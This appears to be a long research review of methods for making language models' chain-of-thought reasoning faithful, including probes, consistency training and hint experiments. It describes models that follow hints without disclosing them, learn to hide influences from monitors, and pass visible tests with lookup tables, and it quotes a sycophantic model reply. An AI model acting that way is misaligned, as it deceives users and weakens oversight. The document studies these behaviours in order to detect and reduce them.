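Replacing a reasoning step in Mistral-7B reduced the answer's probability by an average factor of about 1.07 before LIFT and about 2 after it. On two sets of maths problems, where the answers already depended more on the reasoning, scores for this dependence rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

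The baseline is an imperfect control because it is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 3,000 questions with final answers and no reasoning, whereas LIFT used 1,000 questions with reasoning. Training the baseline to answer without reasoning could strengthen its direct path from question to answer, which would make LIFT's gains look larger than they are.

All of these scores come from the probability of the output, so they don't show what the model has computed before it starts to write. On StrategyQA this matters a great deal, because Mistral's baseline was right 72% of the time without reasoning and only 77% with it. It could reach most of its answers directly, which makes this a task where early answers are likely. The researchers didn't test the LIFT model without reasoning, so it isn't even known whether its direct answers changed. (Qwen3-8B's 40% is worse than guessing on yes/no questions,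 perhaps because some of its direct answers were in the wrong format.)

In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. The question included the information that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. Before LIFT, the model wrote four reasoning steps and answered correctly, and replacing any one step didn't change the answer's probability. After LIFT, it wrote three steps and gave the same answer, but replacing any one of them divided the answer's probability by about 20.

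Swaroop and colleagues infer that the first model's answer was predetermined. That seems right, or at least the model didn't need the text. But the second model could have reached the same answer just as early and learned to abandon it when the text goes wrong.

The truncation results are some evidence that LIFT does more than teach models to follow errors, because truncation inserts no false statement. The truncation measure rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. It is a difference between two log-probabilities, though, so it also rises if the model becomes more certain after reading its complete reasoning. Truncating at the first step compares the full reasoning with none at all, which is close to a test of the direct answer, but the researchers report only the average over all steps.

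### Changing the reinforcement-learning update

Jia and colleagues intervene at a different point. They use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores the answers, and an update to the weights makes the better responses more likely. The researchers leave the responses and scores as they are and change the update in one of four ways:

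- The *update mask* stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update.
- The *gradient mask* lets them attend to the prompt as usual, but blocks the part of the training signal that passes through those attention links.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- *FACT* distorts the prompt's representation in the direction that increases the training loss most, and then trains the model to cope with the distortion.

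A model uses each weight at every token, and ordinary training adds up the contributions to that weight's gradient from all the tokens. If the prompt tokens contribute 0.3, the reasoning tokens 0.5 and the answer tokens 0.4 (invented figures), the ordinary gradient is 1.2. CoT Gradient uses only the 0.5 from the reasoning tokens. But the model also uses the updated weight to read the next question, so training on the reasoning tokens can still increase or decrease how much of the answer it computes before it starts to write.

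The first test trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems with hints, rewarding it for correct answers. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time, so the model could get 75% right by copying it. Ordinary training brought accuracy to about that level. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses, and its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

All four modified updates made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often. This may overstate how often the model disclosed the hint, since the guess was usually correct and would also appear in reasoning that simply solved the problem. The model trained with CoT Gradient also solved substantially more of the problems with wrong guesses than models trained ordinarily or with the other three methods, so CoT Gradient seems to have made the model rely less on the professor's guesses as well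 as making that reliance visible.

The attribution results agree with this. Compared with ordinary training, the prompt's share of the gradient was lower and the reasoning's share was higher, most clearly with CoT Gradient. The researchers also changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, changing it in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing it in the reasoning had about the same effect as changing it in the prompt, or a larger one. FACT's results were less consistent.

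The second test was code repair with Gemma 3 4B. The model received a faulty program and some visible tests, and training rewarded it for passing those tests. It could pass them without fixing the program, by writing a lookup table that lists each test input with its expected output. With every method, the model's programs eventually passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

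The methods differed in what the model wrote before its answer. After ordinary training, its reasoning discussed generic edge cases, and the lookup table appeared only in the answer. The gradient mask had the same problem. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the reasoning first, and the reasoning's share of the gradient also rose. Gemma 3 12B showed much the same pattern.

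A model that drafts the table in its reasoning and then copies it has moved real computation into the text. But it could have decided to use a lookup table before writing the first word. Choosing this strategy takes much less computation than writing the table, and models sometimes make simple choices, such as whether to call a tool, before they start to reason. Researchers could test this by training a probe at the colon to predict whether the final program will contain a table.

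### When attribution moves but the hint still works

The third test is the most informative about generalisation. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math, a set of maths problems, without hints, then added wrong hints when they evaluated it on 1,000 problems. They compared CoT Gradient with ordinary training and left out the two masks, which need too much memory and computation at this scale. The two models were about equally accurate without hints.

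CoT Gradient again lowered the prompt's share of the gradient and raised the reasoning's share. Yet throughout training, the model trained with it followed wrong hints about as often as the model trained ordinarily. Among the responses that followed a hint, mentions of the hint became rarer during ordinary training, while with CoT Gradient the hinted value appeared in about 90% of these responses.

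The prompt's share of the gradient can fall while a hint in the prompt has as much influence as before. One explanation is that the hint now acts through the words of the reasoning, which the gradient shares don't measure. Another is that the model has mostly learned to include the hint in its text. The gradient shares fit the first explanation better, unless the model also wrote longer reasoning.

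It also matters how closely the training resembles the measurement. FACT is the clearest case. For a small distortion of size ε, the distorted loss is approximately

L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ε Σ_k |∂L/∂h_k|

where h contains the prompt's representation and δ is the distortion. Training on this loss therefore also shrinks the gradients with respect to the prompt. In these experiments, FACT distorts the token embeddings, which are the same vectors that the prompt share uses. The main difference is that FACT's loss covers the whole response and the prompt share considers only the answer. A lower prompt share after FACT is thus partly a sign that the training met its own objective.

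Testing the update mask with KL-DE, which compares the model's answers with and without attention to the prompt, is similarly circular because the model was trained under the same mask. CoT Gradient is less circular because it restricts which tokens can change the weights but doesn't directly penalise sensitivity to the prompt. Its effect on the gradient shares is therefore better evidence that the model's computation has changed. The hint tests provide a further check that doesn't depend on gradients.

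None of this shows when the model computes its answer. All four methods still let the reasoning tokens attend to the colon, so an early answer can shape the text that the final answer depends on. In the pens example, a response could open with "It will be £6", justify that price for five more sentences, and still look very faithful by these measures.

### Using a probe as part of the training

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) come closer to probing a model trained for faithfulness, although their probe doesn't read an early answer. Their method, ProFIL, discourages a model from continuing to reason once its answer is available. They force an answer after each step of the original model's reasoning and label every step after the first correct answer as superfluous. They then train an attention probe to recognise superfluous steps from the model's activations. During reinforcement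 learning, a response earns no reward if its average probe score is too high.

The largest absolute effect was for an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The probe flagged 27% of responses after ordinary reinforcement learning and 8% after ProFIL. A length penalty shortened the responses but raised the figure to 37%, so the probe wasn't just measuring length. GPT-4.1, which judged the responses without seeing the probe scores, rated 49% of them as faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. The final ProFIL model solved slightly fewer problems, 18% compared with 21%.

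The main probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can't lower the score by rearranging its own activations. The score therefore depends only on the prompt and the text. A fall from 27% to 8% shows that the trained model writes differently, but it doesn't establish that the model's internal computation changed.

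Parekh and Goyal therefore fitted a second probe to the updated model. It flagged 29% of responses after ordinary training and 7% after ProFIL, similar to the first probe's figures. This makes it less likely that the improvement is an artefact of using the old model to read the responses. But both probes detect whether the model is still writing after its answer has become available, not when the answer became available, so a model with an answer at the colon could satisfy the filter by writing less.

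In 72% of the flagged baseline responses, the model restarted a finished derivation under a heading such as "Approach" or "Solution". No ProFIL response did this, which also suggests a change in presentation. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so the size of the effect could vary between training runs.

### Probes on models trained with and without reasoning

Other studies have probed models before and after training that wasn't meant to improve faithfulness. Their results can show how much a model's internal information normally changes when it learns to reason in writing.

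Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on artificial facts. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write out the relevant facts first. In a comparison task, for example, the question might ask which of three people is tallest, and the second version would list their heights before answering. The researchers trained probes to predict the final answer from each layer at different stages of training.

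In the answer-only model, the answer became readable gradually through the middle layers and was clearest near the output. In the model with reasoning, it was readable at every layer. This can't count as evidence that learning to write reasoning made the answer available earlier, because the probe may have read a token after the question. The description of the method places the probe at the last token of the question, but the researchers explain the result by saying that the reasoning is already in the context, which can only be true at a later token. The high accuracy in the first layers also fits a later token better, since those layers have had little opportunity to look up three heights and compare them.

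Their other results are easier to interpret. Partway through training, the models with reasoning often gave correct answers after incorrect reasoning. This gap between answer and reasoning accuracy was larger and lasted longer on harder tasks, but it later closed. A study that tests a model only once could therefore mistake a temporary stage of training for a lasting effect of the objective.

The task also mattered. When a question required following two relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city, the answer-only model got none of the questions about new entities right, while the model with reasoning got them all right. If a model can't solve a task in a single pass, its answer has to depend on the reasoning, whether or not anyone trains it for faithfulness.

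### Addition before and after ordinary post-training

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton follows a larger model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through three stages of post-training: imitating example responses, learning from preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. The model adds numbers of two, four or six digits, so Dalton can look for the carries, which are intermediate values with a known role, as well as the digits of the result.

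Dalton fitted separate linear probes to the models after the first and last stages. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The second column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common value.

| Value | Most common value | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| Carry out of a column | 55% | 72% | 73% |
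| Digit of the result | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Probes could decode the carries about as well at the end of post-training as at the start. They couldn't decode the digits of the result at either stage, so they detected no early answer that training could have removed. But this negative result is weak, because the probes had at most 192 training problems and had to choose between ten digits. Both models could also answer about 87% of a shared set of problems correctly without reasoning. As in the arithmetic study by Kudo and colleagues, a model may be able to produce an answer on demand even if a probe can't decode it beforehand.

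The written reasoning changed more. For 100 problems, Dalton gave each model reasoning that either it or the other model had written, cut off just before the final answer, and let the model finish.

| Model that answers | No reasoning | Reasoning written after imitation | Reasoning written after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 91% | 95% |

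Reasoning written by the later model led to more correct answers, whichever model read it. Both models benefited about equally, so the improvement seems to come from what the later model writes rather than how it uses the text. Both models did best on these fairly easy sums with no reasoning, so the later model's reasoning mostly helped by introducing fewer mistakes.

On ten problems, the earlier model's reasoning led to a wrong answer even though both models could answer correctly without reasoning. When both models had to continue from this reasoning, the earlier one gave the same wrong answer all ten times and the later one seven times. The sample is small, but it shows that finished reasoning can override a direct answer in a model not trained to depend on its written reasoning.

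Dalton also tested how much the models relied on written carries by preventing later tokens from attending to them. Hiding both the statement that produced a carry and the one that used it cut the final model's accuracy from 93% to 54%, while hiding two random statements cut it to 79%. After the imitation stage, accuracy in the same two tests was 57% and 89%, so at least some of the dependence may predate reinforcement learning.

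After the middle stage of training, in which the model learned from preferences, hiding carry statements changed its predictions much more than it had after the imitation stage, but reasoning didn't significantly improve its accuracy. A model can depend on its reasoning without reasoning well, which is a risk for any training method that rewards only dependence.

### Readable carries that interventions could not control

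The stable carry probes would be more informative if we could show that the model uses the information they read. Dalton tried three ways of switching a carry between 0 and 1, on problems chosen so that the switch should change exactly one digit of the answer. None of the three worked reliably.

Moving the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving them along random directions. A second method learned which part of the activations to swap between two problems. It swapped about half of the dimensions but produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% of the test cases after imitation and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. The third method copied the activations of eight consecutive tokens from a problem with the opposite carry, and it never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 test cases.

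Given these failures, the similar probe accuracy at the two stages is weak evidence that the computation stayed the same. A model could still use the carries but store them across many tokens or in a nonlinear form that the interventions missed.

Dalton forced the models to answer at successive points in the reasoning. They could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few lines, stayed low or unstable for much of the text, and recovered near the end. Dalton counted an answer as stable from the first point at which it and every later forced answer were correct. Across models and number lengths, at most 19% of cases were stable halfway through the reasoning, at most 44% after 80% of the text, and between 40% and 84% by the end.

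Some of the fall probably comes from the interruption itself. If a model is stopped while adding a column of numbers and asked for the total, it may give the number it was about to write. The original answer could also remain in the activations while the unfinished sum temporarily makes a different output more likely. Even so, after ordinary post-training with no faithfulness objective, the first lines of the reasoning were often enough to displace a correct direct answer.

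## What changes inside when training targets hints

In a hint experiment, researchers know one possible influence on the answer because they added it, and they can remove it. This makes it easier to tell whether training has weakened the hint's influence or only changed what the model writes about it. Most studies of such training look only at outputs, but a probing study of models without this training suggests what to look for inside.

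### Predicting whether a hint will change the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict from a model's activations, before it wrote any reasoning, whether a hint was going to change its answer. They used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once for each option with a hint toward that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply that the researchers had written for the model, or an XML tag that gave the "correct choice". The answers with and without the hint determined the label:

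| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| B | B | B | Aligned |
| A | B | A | Resistant |

Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from the text. They differ in how the model answers without the hint. The probe has no access to that run, so it has to predict what the model would have answered to a different prompt. To focus on cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the researchers dropped responses to the expert and XML hints if the reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

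Their main probe isn't linear. It compares a new activation x with each training example x′ and gives more weight to similar ones, where

similarity = exp(−d / L), with d = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

The matrix M stretches the directions that matter most for the prediction, and L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method fits a predictor, updates M from the predictor's gradients, and repeats this ten times.

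Just before the reasoning, the last-layer probes separated motivated responses from the other two kinds with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, well above chance but far below the near-perfect scores that Cox and colleagues found for early answers on their easiest tasks. For the harder distinction between motivated and aligned responses, Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probe with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, that read the hint, the complete reasoning and the final answer. The probe did about as well as the monitor, though it had no access to the reasoning. A probe at the end of the reasoning beat the monitor clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama.

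The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on the evaluated model's responses to the same kind of hint, whereas GPT-5-nano, a small model, judged each response without training examples. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer baseline, but the researchers don't report one.

It is also unclear what the probe detects before the reasoning. The model may already have chosen the hinted option. But models probably follow hints more often when they find a question difficult or the hinted option plausible, and a flexible probe could combine such clues even if the model has not yet chosen an answer. The non-linear probe did better than a linear one in most of the comparisons before the reasoning. These AUCs show that whether a model will follow a hint is partly predictable at that point, but they don't show that it has already chosen its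 answer.

The hint itself is much easier to detect with a probe. At the end of the reasoning, probes identified the hinted option with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy was also high when the model had not followed the hint, so detecting the hint is not evidence that it influenced the answer.

In one example, Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, the researchers tracked this reading through the text. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to about the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. In many responses, though, the hinted option is also the answer the model is about to give, so the late rise may partly reflect that upcoming answer. The hint may also still influence the model during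 the dip, because every later token can attend to the prompt.

For a model trained against hints, it is more useful to test whether a refitted probe can still predict which answers the hint will change than whether the hint is still readable. Testing readability alone isn't enough, because the hint should be readable as long as it is in the prompt.

### Two ways to train a model to ignore hints

Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the output. Let x₀ be a question without a hint and x the same question with one. The researchers let the original model respond to x₀, take this response y, reasoning included, and train the model to write it when it sees x:

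L_BCT = −log p_θ(y | x)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the response it wrote without the hint. The loss does not directly constrain the activations.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that works on the activations instead. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t in the two prompts:

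L_ACT = average over ℓ and t of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x₀)‖²

Here θ₀ is the original weights, which stay fixed. If the activation at some position is (2, 1) without the hint and (3, −1) with it, the squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5, and training pushes it toward zero. The comparison covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. In "A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2?", these are the tokens after the hint. When the researchers tried to match all positions, training became unstable.

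ACT trains the activations at the end of the prompt, where an early answer would be. If a hint has moved these activations toward option B, the loss trains the model to undo that movement. The loss does not apply to the response. A perfectly trained model would process the end of the prompt as the original model did without the hint, so any early answer would be the model's own choice instead of the hinted one.

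Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and replaced the prompt's activations with those from a version without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching every layer and token of the prompt comes close to deleting the hint, so the 86% is best read as an estimate of how a perfectly consistent model would score. Patching only layer 20, a more informative test, raised the figure to 65%. That is a little under half of the gain from patching everything, which suggests that the hint's effect doesn't pass through any single layer.

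Training produced smaller gains, and the two methods did about equally well. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning off) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

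However, the two methods had different effects on the model's internals. While Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations for the hinted and plain prompts rose. Training with ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Two models can therefore become equally resistant to hints even though only one processes the hinted prompt more like the plain one.

Part of the rise under BCT may be ordinary drift from fine-tuning. The ACT loss compares the trained model's activations with the original model's, so if the researchers used that loss to measure the distance, any fine-tuning that changed the activations would increase it. Comparing the trained model's activations with and without the hint would show whether the hint still changes them.

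### Changes at the last token of the prompt

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked more closely at what such training changes. They added two methods that match other internal quantities. AttCT matches attention patterns, and MLPCT matches activations inside the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They trained Gemma 3 4B with each of the four methods and compared the results on 300 MMLU questions with a suggested wrong answer. For each method they calculated the average change in activations at the last token of the prompt:

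Δ = average over x of [h_trained(x) − h_original(x)]

They also included a copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which serves as a control for the effects of fine-tuning as such.

The three activation-level methods changed the model in similar directions. At layer 13, the average cosine similarity between their changes was about 0.75 for the output of the attention block and 0.79 for the feed-forward block. The control's change was much less similar to theirs. BCT's change was almost unrelated to theirs at layer 13 and pointed partly in the opposite direction at layer 28, where the similarities ranged from −0.22 to −0.45.

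Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT uses a distinct mechanism, but their own behavioural results weaken this reading. They measured how much more often a model chose the suggested wrong answer when the suggestion was present:

| Method | What it matches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Output | 0.520 | 0.524 |
| ACT | Residual stream | 0.520 | 0.001 |
| AttCT | Attention patterns | 0.520 | 0.013 |
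| MLPCT | Feed-forward activations | 0.520 | 0.039 |

BCT had no effect on this model, so the direction from BCT training can hardly show how BCT makes a model ignore hints. Irpan and colleagues did get a clear improvement from BCT on Gemma 3 4B, possibly because they searched for the best learning rate for each method.

The evidence for ACT is stronger because it includes a causal test. Gautam and colleagues took the questions that the consistency-trained ACT model answered correctly but the original model answered with the suggested wrong answer. Copying one activation from the ACT model into the original, at layer 26 of the last prompt token, corrected 78% of these answers. Patches at early layers had little effect.

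The researchers read the model's answer from the scores for the option letters directly after the prompt, so it apparently wrote no chain of thought. If so, the last token of the prompt was also the last token before the answer. By layer 26, its activation may already contain the letter the model is about to write, and copying it could transfer a finished answer without showing how the ACT model avoided the hint.

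Another of their tests adds little for a similar reason. They pushed the activations along each method's direction, then subtracted the change this caused in the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer disappeared for all four methods. But at the last token, the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next, so removing the whole change there has to cancel the effect.

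There is fairly good evidence that ACT changes the direct answer internally, at the position where an early answer would be. Repeating the patching with a prompt that ends in "Let's think step by step:" would test whether this change also affects the model's final answer after reasoning.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

BCT is meant to teach a model to stop following hints, but it could also teach the model to stop mentioning them, which might be easier to learn. The target response comes from a prompt without a hint, so it never mentions one. A model that writes "the user prefers B, but…" departs from the target and increases its loss, even if it then answers correctly.

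Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. They trained both models on one kind of hint, an argument for a wrong option that the user claims to have read somewhere. They tested the models with six kinds of hint on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Each method had a control trained the same way but with no hint in either version of the prompt.

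After BCT, both models followed the trained kind of hint less often. When they still switched to the hinted option, they mentioned the hint in a substantially smaller share of responses. That share also fell on average for the five kinds of hint that weren't in the training data. In the BCT control it stayed close to the original model's rate, so the drop comes from the consistency objective rather than fine-tuning in general. The results were least favourable for GPT-OSS 20B, which on average followed the untrained kinds of hint about as often as before but mentioned them less.

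The researchers' alternative, rate matching, ignores the wording altogether. The model writes 128 responses to a question with the hint and 128 without it. Let p_hint and p_clean be the shares that choose the hinted option in each case, and let T be 1 for a response that chooses it and 0 for one that doesn't. Each response to the hinted prompt earns

reward = −(p_hint − p_clean)(T − p_hint)

Suppose the model chooses the hinted option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. A response that follows the hint then gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes the model follow the hint less often until the two rates match and the rewards reach zero. Among responses that don't follow the hint, one that openly discusses and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

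Rate matching reduced hint-following less than BCT did on the trained kind of hint. On the other kinds, it did about as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS. It did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained kind, but mentions of the trained kind fell for GPT-OSS. Imran and colleagues warn that rewarding only outcomes does not guarantee openness, since a model can learn that responses with innocent-looking reasoning tend to end in rewarded answers.

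The mention rate, used here to measure silence, covers only questions where the hint changed the model's answer. These questions are selected separately for each model, and training changes which ones qualify. Suppose a hint sways the original model on 100 questions, and the model mentions the hint on 60 of them. If training makes the model resist the hint on 50 of those 60 and changes nothing else, the hint still sways it on 50 questions, and it mentions the hint on 10 of them. The mention rate falls from 60% to 20% even though no response has become less open.

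Such a shift would be plausible, because a model that discusses a hint openly may reject it more easily. For GPT-OSS 20B, the shift can't simply reflect fewer swayed answers, because hints not used in training swayed the model as often as before on average. However, the set of swayed answers could still have changed. Comparing the models on questions where the hint sways all of them would resolve most of this uncertainty.

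A second problem is that a model unsure of its answer will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to report. The researchers sampled one response with the hint and one without, and the models got at most about a quarter of these questions right. Switches away from the hinted option give a rough idea of how often chance switches happen. They were rare compared with switches toward it, so the hint probably caused most of the latter.

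Imran and colleagues didn't examine activations, but their models would suit the kind of probe Mirtaheri and Belkin used. If BCT has left a hint's influence intact and only removed signs of it from the text, a refitted probe should predict the remaining switches about as well as it does in the BCT control.

### Training a model to disclose the hint

The opposite approach lets hints influence the answer but trains the model to say so. Miles Turpin and colleagues proposed one such method, *verbalization fine-tuning*, in 2025. As Hase and Potts describe it, when a monitor has failed to detect a hint's influence, a language model rewrites the reasoning to state that influence. The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the rewritten reasoning.

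Hase and Potts's own method, counterfactual simulation training, starts with a similar rewriting step but also trains the model not to report influences that weren't there. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a hint and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer without the hint.
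3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make its reliance on the hint explicit. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

With r⁺ and y⁺ for the successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ for the misleading ones, the loss is

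L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

R gives more weight to examples where the reasoning made a difference to the simulator, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially recognised 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. After training, it recognised 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning text and not from changes that made the model's answers more predictable.

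In one example, a person ate the last donut although their husband had said he was saving it. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model noted the user's view, argued that eating the donut was a minor matter, and answered no. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. The reasoning before training also mentioned the hint, but gave no sign that the hint had decided the answer.

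The answer stayed the same while the explanation changed completely. We would expect this if training had changed only the text, but a change in computation could also produce it. The trained model now works out in writing what it would have said without the hint, which it may not have done before, even internally. A probe for the unhinted answer at the colon could help distinguish these possibilities. If the probe worked equally well before and after training, the model probably already had that answer before training and has only learned to report it.

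The low rate of false alarms needs an explanation, because the model has to distinguish cases where the hint made a difference from cases where it didn't. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results suggest that some of the information needed to do this is available before the reasoning starts. But the model may not need it. It can write out its own answer, compare that with the hint, and report an influence whenever it follows the hint instead. The report could be accurate even though this procedure requires no access to the model's earlier computation.

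How well the training generalises also bears on what the model has learned. Hase and Potts used six kinds of hint in training and six others for testing. They combined the simulator's success on both kinds of case into one score:

G-mean = √(share of influenced cases recognised × share of uninfluenced cases recognised)

On the unseen hints, gpt-oss-120b reached 81% with rewritten reasoning and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. Rewriting left the average length of the reasoning almost unchanged (133 words, compared with 137 before), whereas reinforcement learning increased it to 187. The gain from rewriting therefore doesn't come simply from longer reasoning.

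Hints *against* an option, such as the programmer's comment "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM", changed Qwen3-235B's answer almost as often as hints in favour of one (18% and 22% of the time). Yet training on them raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour. A general ability to report what influenced an answer should have covered both kinds of hint, so it seems more likely that the model learned to recognise and report a particular kind of influence. There was also no transfer between training on hints and training on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most.

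In a direct comparison by the developers of counterfactual simulation training, their method raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. These scores depend entirely on what the simulator can infer from outputs, so they don't show whether either method changed the activations that lead to the answer. Jia and colleagues' CoT Gradient produced a similar pattern, in which the model included the hinted value in its reasoning far more often but followed hints as much as before.

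### Whether faithful reasoning has to mention the hint

All of these studies treat mentioning the hint as a sign of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it measures only whether a model reports an influence the researchers know about. To support this, they test whether a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

Let c be the reasoning that a model writes without the hint and c_h the silent reasoning it writes with it. The researchers combine each prompt with the other's reasoning and record the probability p of the hinted answer:

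direct effect = p(x with hint, c) − p(x without hint, c)

indirect effect = p(x without hint, c_h) − p(x without hint, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint or the reasoning written under it. If adding only the hint raises this probability to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If adding only the reasoning raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

For hints from a "Stanford professor", the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three smaller models on all three benchmarks. Its size relative to the direct effect depended on the model and the hint. Generally, the direct effect was larger when an XML tag gave the answer, and the indirect effect was larger when black squares marked the supposedly correct options. In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under the XML hint made the hinted answer less likely.

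Zaman and Srivastava conclude that silent reasoning isn't purely post-hoc. Their result shows that the text can carry a hint's influence to the answer, but not whether the model settled on the answer before writing the text. A model that settles on B as soon as it processes the professor's opinion, then writes a persuasive case for B, would also produce a large indirect effect, because that case would make B more likely in any prompt. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the model hadn't already settled on B at the colon.

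Their readings from inside the model have a similar limit. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of the attention blocks while models wrote reasoning that contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor". The words still appeared among the lens's top five tokens at some positions, often near the word "answer", after contrasting words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The models apparently kept drawing on the hint while they wrote. This fits the late rise in Mirtaheri and Belkin's example, but doesn't show how much the hint contributed to the answer at any of these points.

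If models omit hints only because they have to be brief, they might mention a hint in one response and not in another. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, and below 50% for the two Llama models. For the other kinds of hint, it hardly rose as k increased. They see the increase as a sign that many of the responses that omit the hint are merely incomplete.

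This measure can make a model look open about hints it rarely mentions. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The curves for the other hints may be flat simply because the rate per response was close to zero. Someone who monitors a model also usually sees one response rather than the best of 16.

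Mentions are also hard to count. The language model that judged whether reasoning mentioned the hint agreed with the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but most responses contained no mention, which makes agreement easy. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated their comparison with other faithfulness tests on responses that contained no hint-related words, and their conclusions held. With a judge like this one, small differences in mention rates between two trained models would still mean little.

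The dispute affects what training should reward. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will optimise for mentions of artificial hints instead of for reasoning that reflects what drove the answer, and they note that the tests of verbalization fine-tuning closely resembled its training data. The weak results on hints against an option suggest the worry is justified. But their argument doesn't cover a model that stops mentioning hints after training while still following them. The need to keep reasoning short is unlikely to explain that omission, because the same model had room to mention the hints before.
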